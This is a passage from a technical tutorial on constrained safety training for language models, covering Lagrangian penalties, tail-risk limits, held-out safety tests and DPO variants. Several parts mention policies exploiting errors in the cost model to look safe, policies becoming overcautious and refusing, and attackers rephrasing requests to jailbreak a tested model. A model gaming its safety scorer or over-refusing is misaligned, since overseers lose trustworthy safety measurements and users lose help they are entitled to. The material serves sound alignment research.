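| The cost and multiplier rise and fall, with the multiplier peaking a quarter of a cycle later | The multiplier is lagging and overshooting | Lower its learning rate, or add a proportional term or the optimistic correction |
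| The multiplier keeps climbing and the cost stays over the limit | The policy can't reach the limit, or the cost model scores safe answers too high | Read the costliest answers, then loosen the limit or correct the cost model |
| The cost drops far below the limit while the reward falls and refusals rise | The multiplier went too high and the policy is now too cautious | Use an earlier version, or restart with a lower rate or a cap |
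| The average cost is fine but the share of responses above zero rises | Very safe answers are hiding a growing number of harmful ones | Use a stricter limit than the average |
| The cost falls but people find no fewer harmful answers | The policy is exploiting errors in the cost model | Label new answers and retrain the cost model |

With a fixed penalty there is no multiplier to plot, so the developer should track the share of batches that receive the penalty. A share near zero means the limit has no effect. A share near 100% means the policy is training on an ordinary weighted sum, either because it cannot meet the limit or because the threshold has the wrong sign.

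If the curves are still cycling when the run ends, the last version of the policy is not necessarily the best. The developer can save versions from several points in the cycle and test each on new prompts for both harm and over-refusal.

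## Choosing a stricter limit than average harm

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce harmful responses regularly. Suppose 90% of its responses have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 12. The average is −0.6, which is under a limit of zero, but one response in ten is harmful. The table compares this uneven policy with an even one whose responses all have a cost of −0.6.

| Measure | Uneven policy | Even policy |
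|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Average cost, counting negative costs as zero | 1.2 | 0 |
| Share of responses with a positive cost | 10% | 0% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | 12 | −0.6 |

Average cost can be low even when some responses are harmful, because very safe responses offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started from a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. More training under an average limit did not make it safer.

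Tightening the average limit may not help either. The uneven policy could meet a limit of −3 by lowering the cost of its safe responses from −2 to about −4.7 without changing the harmful ones. Similarly, when Hounie and colleagues trained a model to rank search results, neither a stricter average limit nor a larger fixed penalty removed the largest violations. The worst 5% of violations averaged 120 with an average limit and 2.4 when the limit applied to every example.

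Counting negative costs as zero stops them from offsetting positive ones, but some responses can still fail when the average is low. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove this in *Beyond Average Safety* with a case where a fraction α of examples are just over a threshold τ and the rest are at zero, so the average is only about ατ. When no costs are negative, the fraction above τ can't be much larger than α for the same average. For example, an average of 1.2 allows at most 10% of responses to reach a cost of 12, and an average of 0.12 allows at most 1%.

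### Penalising each harmful response

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, sets negative costs to zero before averaging. Its policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big]$$

CS-RLHF has a similar formula, but it averages the costs first and then sets a negative result to zero. For the uneven policy, CS-RLHF's penalty is zero and RePO's is 1.2λ.

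Each RePO update has four steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the algorithm separates those with a positive cost from the rest.
2. The safe responses count towards the update only through their reward.
3. The unsafe responses count through their reward minus λ times their cost, divided by 1 + λ.
4. The algorithm raises λ in proportion to the batch's average positive cost, up to a maximum.

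The penalty weight λ can never fall, because the average in the last step is never negative. Almost every large batch will contain a few responses with positive costs, so in a long training run λ will probably climb to its maximum and stay there. RePO then applies a fixed penalty to each unit of positive cost, and a harmful response with a high enough reward can still score higher than a safe one after the penalty. The developer's choice of maximum therefore matters as much as the limit of zero.

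The table shows the results for two models. The change in reward is measured from the starting model.

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model (%) | Safe according to GPT-4 (%) | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | 6.24 | 43.99 | 23.74 | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58 | 51.16 | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08 | 72.03 | +1.01 |
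| Llama3.2-3B, start | 7.51 | 41.59 | 21.98 | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74 | 45.91 | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46 | 68.60 | +0.16 |

On Alpaca-7B, RePO and Safe RLHF reached similar average costs, but Safe RLHF produced more than twice as many unsafe responses. RePO did not reduce helpfulness in either model, at least according to the reward model used in training. The Llama comparison is fairer because Peng and colleagues trained both policies themselves, whereas their Alpaca baseline was a model that the Safe RLHF team had released.

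GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model did. Part of the gap arises because GPT-4 judged responses to mostly different prompts. The policy may also have exploited errors in the cost model.

The published update may also fail on prompts where the policy usually gives a harmful answer. Suppose the policy gives the serial-killer instructions (reward 3, cost 4) 80% of the time and otherwise refuses (reward −1, cost −3). The critics predict the averages, a reward of 2.2 and a cost of 2.6. The refusal's reward is 3.2 below the prediction, and its low cost doesn't offset this because the update scores safe responses only on reward. The instructions' cost is 1.4 above the prediction, so even a very large λ penalises them by only about 1.4. The update therefore discourages the refusal more than the instructions, and the instructions become more likely.

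Ordinary Safe RLHF would favour the refusal here at any λ above 0.57. RePO drops the cost of safe responses from the update. If it instead set that cost to zero and trained the cost critic on the resulting values, it could also favour the refusal at any λ above 1. Alpaca-7B often gave safe answers to begin with, which may be why the problem did not show up in the results.

### Limiting the worst responses

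RePO's penalty is the same for one response with a cost of 12 as for twelve responses with a cost of 1. A developer who cares more about severe harm can limit the worst part of the cost distribution instead.

One option is to limit the share of bad cases. Entesari and Fazlyab do this for supervised fine-tuning by letting at most 5% of safety examples become noticeably less likely under the new model. A count of failures changes in whole-number jumps, so it provides no gradient for training. They replace it with a ramp that is never below the true count. An example 0.1 under the threshold counts as 0, one exactly at the threshold counts as 1, and one 0.1 over it counts as 2.

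Hounie and colleagues point out that limiting the share of failures does not limit how bad they are. Limiting conditional value at risk (CVaR) also limits their severity, because CVaR is the average cost of the worst responses, such as the worst tenth. For this reason, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) prefer CVaR to a single cut-off point in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*.

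Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, go further and compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. They call the method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Imagine sorting each model's costs from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. If Q(q) is the cost at position q, where 0 is the lowest cost and 1 the highest, RAD requires

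$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q),\, 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

κ is the required improvement, and the weight w(q) sets how much each position matters. The weights can be equal, or they can count only the worst tenth, as CVaR weights do.

During training, RAD samples responses, estimates the costs at a set of positions and gives each response a bonus for every position whose cost it does not exceed. With CVaR weights, all responses outside the worst tenth get the same full bonus, so making a safe answer safer does not increase its bonus. The comparison uses a smoothed form of optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another. The smoothing lets small changes in the costs give useful gradients. RAD needs no critic, and its training used two GPUs, compared with four for Safe RLHF.

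The formula's weakness is that it counts improvements but not losses. Suppose every response from the reference model has a cost of 0, and a new policy lowers the cost to −12 for 90% of responses and raises it to 20 for the other 10%. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which satisfies a κ of 10 even though the worst responses are much worse. The average cost is −8.8, so the policy would fail an average limit of −10.

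RAD with equal weights is looser than an ordinary average limit. Any policy that lowers the average by κ satisfies it, but some policies satisfy it without lowering the average by that much. The proof that RAD reduces risk by κ assumes that the policy is no worse than the reference at any position. Chittepu and colleagues report that shortfalls usually shrink towards zero as training converges, but the constraint does not require this. A developer could avoid relying on the assumption by limiting CVaR directly.

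The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, with a κ of 10 for RAD and an average limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. The table also includes results on HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, where GPT-4o-mini judged which response was less harmful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Method | Weight on the worst tenth | Safe according to the cost model (%) | HarmBench wins and losses against Safe RLHF (%) | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
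|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | – | 93 | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 10% | 92 | 38.0 and 39.8 | Similar |
| RAD, linear weights | 19% | 94 | 34.2 and 28.9 | Lower |
| RAD, power weights | 27% | 96 | 30.4 and 20.7 | Similar |
| RAD, exponential weights | 27% | 96 | 28.0 and 19.9 | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 100% | 97 | 28.6 and 24.9 | Lower |

Equal weights did not improve safety, as expected from the argument above. The gains came from putting more weight on the worst responses. CVaR weights produced the highest share of safe responses but reduced helpfulness, while power and exponential weights improved safety almost as much without clearly reducing helpfulness. Choosing the CVaR policy over Safe RLHF means accepting a higher average safety cost in exchange for a lower one in the worst tenth of responses. These differences are small, and RAD and Safe RLHF used different reinforcement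 learning algorithms.

Training on the worst responses takes many samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that simple sampling discards every response outside the tail. A batch of 64 responses contains about six from the worst 10%, but often none from the worst 1%.

The developer also has to choose the weights before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model takes the desired level of caution as an input, so it can be used for both a medical service and a general assistant.

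### Testing the policy on held-out prompts

All of these methods estimate costs from limited samples, so a policy can look safe during training partly by luck. High-confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF), which Chittepu and colleagues developed in 2025, therefore sets some prompts aside for a final test, and a policy that fails is not released.

To make a pass more likely, HC-RLHF trains against a pessimistic limit:

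$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of the costs} \;\le\; d$$

K depends on the batch size, the number of held-out prompts and the desired confidence. The team made it several times larger than a single statistical test would need, because training checks the same data repeatedly and the policy can overfit to it. With batches of 128 responses, 4,000 held-out prompts and 90% confidence, K is about 0.5. If the costs have a standard deviation of 2, their average must be about 1 below the limit.

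This training limit also discourages policies whose costs vary widely. The costs in the opening example have a standard deviation of 4.2, so the pessimistic estimate is −0.6 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 1.5, well over zero. However, unusually safe responses also increase the standard deviation. With a K of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, lowering a response's cost stops reducing the estimate once that cost is 4 below the average.

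After training, the policy answers each held-out prompt, the cost model scores the answers, and the developer calculates an upper bound on the true average cost. HC-RLHF uses Student's t-test, which for large samples is almost the same as the normal approximation. At 95% confidence, the bound is

$$\text{upper bound} = \text{average cost} + 1.645 \times \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

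where n is the number of prompts. Suppose the average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 2 and the limit is zero:

- With 100 prompts, the bound is −0.2 + 1.645 × 0.2 = 0.13, and the policy fails.
- With 400 prompts, the bound is −0.2 + 1.645 × 0.1 = −0.04, and the policy passes.

The policy is equally safe in both cases, but the larger sample gives better evidence. With these figures, the policy needs a sample of at least 271 prompts to pass. A developer should collect more than that, because the measured average varies by chance. If the true average is −0.2, the policy will fail a 400-prompt test about 36% of the time. Reducing that to 20% takes about 620 prompts.

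In 30 trials with a small model and a limit of zero, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy. Thirty successes are just enough to suggest a failure rate below 10%, the rate the team had allowed. But every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show how well the test catches unsafe ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama3.2-3B with five limits from 0 to −12, running each setting only once. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

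HC-RLHF did not seem to reduce helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4 model rated HC-RLHF's Llama policy more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It rated the HC-RLHF policy more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. Some of this advantage may come from HC-RLHF's reinforcement learning algorithm, which was not PPO.

### What a pass guarantees

A pass at 95% confidence means that if a policy's average cost were over the limit, the procedure would release it at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that 95% of responses are safe. The uneven policy from the opening example is harmful one time in ten, but it would usually pass with a few hundred prompts. A larger sample would make it more likely to pass, because its true average cost is below zero.

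A developer who wants a guarantee about how often harm occurs should test the share of harmful responses instead of the average harm. If none of 299 independent responses are harmful, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%.

The t-test also assumes that the average of the sampled costs roughly follows a normal distribution, which is risky when harm is rare but severe. If one response in 1,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. Chittepu and colleagues offer a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the costs but is much harder to pass. If costs can range from −20 to 20, the policy with an average of −0.2 would need about 60,000 prompts to pass.

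The guarantee also applies to the cost model's scores, not to actual harm. This is a particular problem for HC-RLHF because the team trained its cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that fix the zero point. Adding a constant to every score could therefore turn a pass into a failure. RAD's constraint compares two policies, so adding the same constant to both policies' scores makes no difference.

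The most direct solution is to have people judge the held-out responses. Chen and colleagues use human ratings to set a filter, without changing the model itself. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the filter removes any whose machine score is over a cut-off. People rate the responses to a set of test prompts, and the researchers choose the loosest cut-off that keeps an upper bound on CVaR within the limit, counting only the worst response that passes the filter for each prompt. The bound holds for large samples even if the machine scores agree poorly with people, but a poor scorer makes the filter reject more good responses.

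No version of the test covers new kinds of prompts. The proof for HC-RLHF assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that attackers may rephrase requests to avoid detection. A policy tested on ordinary questions could pass and still be easy to jailbreak. Developers should test important groups of prompts separately, including jailbreaks, and repeat the test when usage changes.

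### Setting the limit

A limit such as −3 or −10 is hard to interpret because the scale of the costs depends on how the cost model was trained. Chen and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score of 0.85, which might be unacceptable in a workplace chat but fine in a historical study. It is easier to start with an understandable tolerance, such as no severe harm in the test set and minor harm in at most 1% of responses. The developer can then train policies with several limits, have people label a sample of responses from each, and choose the loosest limit that meets the tolerance.

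A stricter limit isn't always better, especially if the cost model is noisy. Pandit and colleagues argue that enforcing safety on every response makes training brittle, because the worst violation determines the result. RePO partly avoids this by averaging the violations, but the penalty still keeps rising if the cost model wrongly assigns a positive cost to a harmless answer.

*Safety Game* (2025) presents evidence for a shared limit on total risk. Its method chooses among candidate responses without retraining the model. With the best fixed cut-off for each response, the method chose safe answers to 338 of 440 prompts. With a limit on total risk and the same safety classifier, it chose safe answers to 419. The classifier had given the additional answers a 10% to 50% chance of being unsafe, but people considered them safe. A strict limit on each response is therefore most useful when the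 classifier is accurate or the possible harm is severe.

Harmless requests need their own limit, since a policy can meet any safety limit by refusing everything. Hounie and colleagues trained a model to keep the probability of a refusal above a minimum on every unsafe prompt and below a maximum on every safe one. The model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with average limits lowered the win rate by 9%. This method trains on example refusals and has no cost model, but a developer could add a similar limit on over-refusal to any of the methods above.

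### When no policy passes

If the candidate model fails the test, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found". The proof counts this outcome as safe, but that holds only if what the developer does next is safe. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the developer may return to the base model, which could be a poor choice. In the RAD experiments, the cost model rated only 55% of the starting model's responses safe. An older model that has passed the same test is a better fallback, and if there isn't one, the developer should delay the release.

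If a policy fails because its upper bound is over the limit, but its average cost is under, the developer may just need a larger test. If the average itself is over the limit, it is worth checking whether any policy could pass, for example by training one briefly to minimize cost while ignoring the reward. If even that policy fails, the limit may be too strict for the model, the KL penalty may be too strong, or the cost model may be assigning positive costs to safe answers.

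Sometimes a few prompts make a strict limit impossible to meet. Hounie and colleagues relax the limit for individual examples but penalize the square of each increase. Exceeding the original limit by 4 on one example then adds the same penalty as exceeding it by 1 on sixteen, so training avoids large violations first. A cost model rated 96% of responses harmless with strict limits, compared with 77% and 60% for two relaxed versions. The relaxed models stayed closer to the original model on ordinary instructions.

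After any change, the developer needs new held-out prompts. If ten unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A developer who reuses the same prompts may also start choosing changes that happen to suit those prompts. If new prompts are scarce, the developer can decide in advance how many policies to test and divide the allowed error among them. With five policies and a total allowed error of 5%, each test would need 99% confidence.

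## Finding the penalty without reinforcement learning

Safe RLHF adjusts the multiplier while reinforcement learning changes the policy, and these joint updates can oscillate. In 2024, two research groups found the multiplier without reinforcement learning. Constrained DPO (C-DPO) alternates between training a complete policy and adjusting the multiplier. One-Shot Safety Alignment calculates the multiplier before training the final policy.

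### Relabelling pairs in rounds

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, built C-DPO on ordinary DPO, which only needs to know which of two responses to prefer. A reward model and a cost model make that choice. Each round has four steps:

1. For every stored pair of responses, calculate r − λc for both and mark the higher one as preferred.
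2. Train a policy on the relabelled pairs with DPO.
3. Sample four responses from this policy to each of 1,000 prompts and average their costs.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the amount by which the average exceeds the limit, or lower it if the average is under.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy with the highest reward among those that met the limit.

The multiplier λ can change which of two responses is labeled as preferred. In the serial-killer example, the refusal outscores the instructions only when λ is above 0.57. DPO therefore trains the model to prefer the refusal when λ is 1, but the instructions when λ is 0.4, because they then score 1.2 points higher.

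The proof behind C-DPO assumes each label is drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so at a λ of 0.4 the instructions would win only 77% of the time. To save computation, Liu and colleagues always preferred the higher-scoring response. A lead of 0.1 then counts as much as a lead of 10, and the trained policy may differ from the best policy for that λ.

C-DPO ran on a single 40-gigabyte GPU because the team trained only LoRA adapters. The stored responses needed scoring only once. But every new multiplier requires another DPO run, and the experiment used 15 rounds, each with 4,000 new responses and up to 3,000 training steps.

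The multiplier started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4. The table gives average scores for five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts. Beaver-v1 is the policy from the first round of Safe RLHF.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness alone | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

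With a λ of 0.4, C-DPO met the cost limit of zero and scored far higher on reward than Beaver-v1. But Beaver-v1 was much safer than the limit required, so C-DPO with a λ of 1 is the fairer comparison. It scored 2.51 points higher than Beaver-v1 on reward and 2.17 points higher on cost. This comparison is still uneven, because C-DPO started from Llama-2-7B and Beaver-v1 from the older Alpaca-7B. The scorers used to relabel the pairs were also used to grade the results.

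The λ = 0.4 policy also shows that a limit on average cost can still allow harmful answers. Its costs had a standard deviation of 16.70, so many of its answers were probably still harmful. When a user asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, its answer recommended scouting a route and hiding the goods from customs, while the λ = 1 policy's answer covered licences and customs declarations.

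Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that C-DPO's update lets the multiplier λ fall below zero. With C-DPO's learning rate of 0.04 and limit of zero, an average cost of −5 would take λ from 0.1 to −0.1, and the next round would reward harm. This did not happen in the published run, but it could with a model that is already safe.

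### The best policy for each multiplier

Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated training runs by calculating what each one would ideally produce. Their safety score, g, is the cost with its sign reversed. They also replace the fixed limit with a requirement that average safety exceed the reference model's by at least a margin b. Adding a constant to every safety score therefore has no effect, even if the constant differs between prompts.

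Write h for a response's safety score minus the reference model's average and minus b. The policy meets the margin when its average h is at least zero. For a given λ, the combined score is s = r + λh, and the policy should maximise the average of s minus the KL penalty. The solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with s:

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{s(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_\lambda(x)}, \qquad Z_\lambda(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{s(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

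Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for s:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\lambda(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z_\lambda(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[s] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\lambda(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda)$$

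Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π_λ and the best value is β log Z. Averaging that value over prompts gives the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) + \lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]\right]$$

The right multiplier minimises D. A policy that meets the margin has an average h of at least zero, so adding λh cannot lower its score. D(λ) is therefore never below the best value that such a policy can achieve. If some policy exceeds the margin, the minimum of D equals that best value.

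The slope of D is the average of h under π_λ. A negative slope means the policy is not safe enough and λ should rise. The curvature is the variance of the safety scores divided by β, averaged over prompts. Since a variance cannot be negative, D is convex, and a simple search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. With several kinds of harm, D has one multiplier for each and stays convex.

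Every average in the formula is over responses from the reference model. A developer can sample and score those responses once, then try any λ by giving response i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(r_i + \lambda g_i)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{(r_j + \lambda g_j)/\beta}}$$

The sum covers all sampled responses to the same prompt. Trying another multiplier takes some arithmetic instead of a training run.

### Two responses worked through

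In a simple example, β is 1 and the reference model gives two answers to a single prompt equally often. The harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a safety score of −2, and the safe answer has a reward of 0 and a safety score of 2. The average safety score starts at 0 and must rise by 1.

If the safe answer has probability p, average safety is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2. Setting this to 1 gives p = 0.75, or odds of three to one. Apart from a shared constant, the combined scores are 2λ for the safe answer and 2 − 2λ for the harmful one, so the odds of the safe answer are e^(4λ−2). Solving for odds of three gives

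$$\lambda = \frac{2 + \ln 3}{4} \approx 0.775$$

The dual function reaches the same answer without using p:

$$D(\lambda) = \ln\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^{2-3\lambda} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{\lambda}\right)$$

| λ | Probability of the safe answer | Average safety | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | −1.52 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.775 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0.43 |

With no constraint, the safe answer's probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.12. At the minimum of D, the average reward is 0.50 and the KL penalty is 0.13, and the difference is the 0.37 in the table.

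Without the KL penalty, the best policy would always give the harmful answer when λ is below 0.5 and the safe one when λ is above 0.5, so no multiplier would make the 75% mixture the unique best policy.

### MoCAN and PeCAN

Huang and colleagues turn the calculation into two algorithms. MoCAN is for developers who have a reward model and a safety model:

1. Sample many responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them.
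2. Calculate the average safety score and choose the margin.
3. Find the λ that minimises D by gradient descent.
4. Relabel pairs of responses at random, using the Bradley-Terry formula with r + λg as the score.
5. Train the policy once with DPO.

PeCAN needs only people's comparisons. It relies on the link between rewards and probabilities that underlies DPO, and trains one model on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons. The safety score of a response is then

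$$g(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{safe}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

The helpfulness model gives the reward in the same way. PeCAN is possible only because the constraint uses a margin rather than a fixed limit, which makes the unknown prompt term cancel. The rest of PeCAN follows MoCAN, with these log-probability ratios in place of the scores. It takes three DPO runs in total, so it is "one-shot" only in that no run has to be repeated for each new guess at λ.

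### Predicted and measured safety

To test MoCAN, Huang and colleagues used the same Alpaca-7B model as Safe RLHF to sample 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They calculated multipliers for eight margins, trained a policy with each, and measured safety on separate test prompts.

| λ | Predicted gain in safety | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
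| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fell within the measured interval, one of them at its edge. In the other two cases the policy was slightly safer than predicted. This is strong evidence that DPO can get close to the calculated policy. It is weaker evidence about actual harm, because the Safe RLHF cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements.

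As a separate check, GPT-4-turbo compared each policy's answers with Alpaca-7B's. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was the safest method tested, ahead of Safe RLHF and of DPO trained on a single quality. However, the test used Safe RLHF's first-round policy, and its final one might have done better.

PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to PeCAN's log-probabilities, which predicted people's choices less reliably than the trained scorers did. The sample answers may reflect the same problem. When a user asked for help with a phishing email, the reply from PeCAN's policy was not to write one without first getting the victims' consent.

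Each final model took about 15 hours on one 48-gigabyte GPU. Huang and colleagues expect Safe RLHF to need 40 to 60 hours, but they extrapolated this from another constrained method.

### When the calculation goes wrong

Errors in the scorers make the calculated multiplier less reliable. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the true safety gain can fall short of the margin. Let ε be the typical error in the safety difference between two responses from the reference model. In the worked example, the shortfall is at most about 1.5ε. If the policy moved nearly all its probability to a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the bound would rise to about 7.8ε. The further the policy moves from the reference model, the more it depends on scores for rare responses, where errors can be large.

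The theorem also guarantees nearly the best possible reward, but only if the truly best policy meets the safety limit under the learned safety model. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* that a developer can hardly verify this condition. An overly harsh safety model might rule that policy out. The objection affects only helpfulness, since the proof of the safety bound does not use this assumption.

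Wei and colleagues propose PD-DPO, which first trains a policy on helpfulness with DPO and uses that policy in place of a reward model. It then trains another policy with a modified DPO loss that needs no cost model. Their guarantees account for how errors in the learned preferences affect the final policy.

Coverage is a more practical problem, because the formula can only reweight responses that the reference model produced. If the model answers a certain prompt safely 1% of the time, 128 samples contain no safe answer in 28% of cases, and 20 samples contain none in 82%. The calculation then needs a larger multiplier to get enough safety from the other prompts. Huang and colleagues saw this effect with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, when their multiplier came out too high, especially for large margins. About 600 prompts were enough to keep it stable. A developer with a fixed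 budget should therefore sample more responses before adding more prompts. Wei and colleagues' online version of PD-DPO collects new comparisons during training, and its guarantees do not depend on the coverage of an existing dataset.

Finally, a real network may be unable to match the closed form. MoCAN's predictions suggest that the gap was small for Alpaca-7B, even with LoRA adapters of rank 8, but it could be larger with a smaller network or a stricter margin. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues that works directly with the policies a network can represent and goes back to alternating between training the policy and updating the multiplier.

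### Steering a frozen model

Once the multiplier is known, a developer can also skip the final training run. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which solves the same one-variable problem with a fixed limit on cost. It then uses the combined score r − λc to choose among a frozen model's responses. The simplest version, best-of-20, generates 20 responses to each request and returns the one with the highest score.

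The slope of the dual function never decreases, so LARA finds λ by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. The team used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To be cautious, they recalculated λ on 10,000 random resamplings of this data, which took about two minutes, and chose one near the top of the resulting values. Resampling accounts for chance variation in the choice of prompts, but not for new kinds of prompts.

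Best-of-20 only approximates the closed form, though the paper treats it as an exact counterpart. In the worked example, the closed form gives the safe answer 75% of the time at a λ of 0.775. Twenty samples would almost certainly include both answers, and best-of-20 would then always return the safe one. At a λ of 0.4, it would always return the harmful one. Because different prompts switch at different values of λ, the average cost over many prompts still changes fairly smoothly, as the results for Llama-3.2-3B show.

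| Limit on average cost | λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

LARA met every limit that the model could reach. But the multiplier rose tenfold as the limit tightened from −4.25 to −4.50, where the reward hardly counts, and no multiplier could reach −5. Choosing among a frozen model's answers can't yield one safer than the safest it generates, so meeting a stricter limit requires sampling more responses or training the model.

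On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with a λ of 0.6 scored higher on helpfulness than SafeDPO, which trains on pairs with safety labels, and about the same on harmlessness. Separate reward and cost models provided the scores. Safe RLHF still balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best. Best-of-20 was very harmful with a λ of 0, and a λ of 2 made it less helpful but only slightly safer.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings, however, were almost the same for all three multipliers. The team thinks this is because it confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the multiplier may also mainly change features that affect the scoring models' ratings and not those of other judges. Human ratings could settle the question.

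LARA can also guide a model token by token, but the multiplier is then only a rule of thumb, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible continuation, and there are far too many to calculate. Two of the three token-level methods in the experiment scored unfinished text poorly, and all three made the Llama model less helpful than it was without steering, according to the scoring models. The strongest, CD-Q, trains a separate model to predict the final score from an unfinished response.

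*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) estimates a new multiplier at every token. Its method, SITAlign, uses a quadratic approximation to the dual function because repeated search would be too slow. The safety limit applies to each prompt separately, so safe answers to easy prompts cannot offset harmful answers elsewhere. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) drops the multiplier, arguing that tuning one makes it hard to maximise reward while keeping practically every response safe.

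LARA's main advantage is that a developer can change the limit in minutes using responses that are already scored. However, each request requires 20 responses and 40 scores. Setting up LARA took 40,000 responses, compared with 128,000 for MoCAN, but the extra responses per request cancel that saving after about 4,600 requests. MoCAN also has to train a model, so the break-even point is later. LARA makes most sense for trying out limits or for a service with few users, since training a model would probably take less compute for a busy chatbot.

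## Training directly on pairs with safety labels

C-DPO and PeCAN use DPO for the final training run, but both need scores for helpfulness and harm before that run can start. Other methods build safety into the DPO loss itself, so that a developer can train on people's judgments with less scoring or none. Most of them start from the quantity

$$u = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

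where y_w is the preferred response in a pair and y_l is the other one. When u is positive, training has raised the odds of y_w against y_l compared with the reference model. Ordinary DPO minimises −log σ(u), which gets smaller as u grows.

### Adding a harm score to the loss

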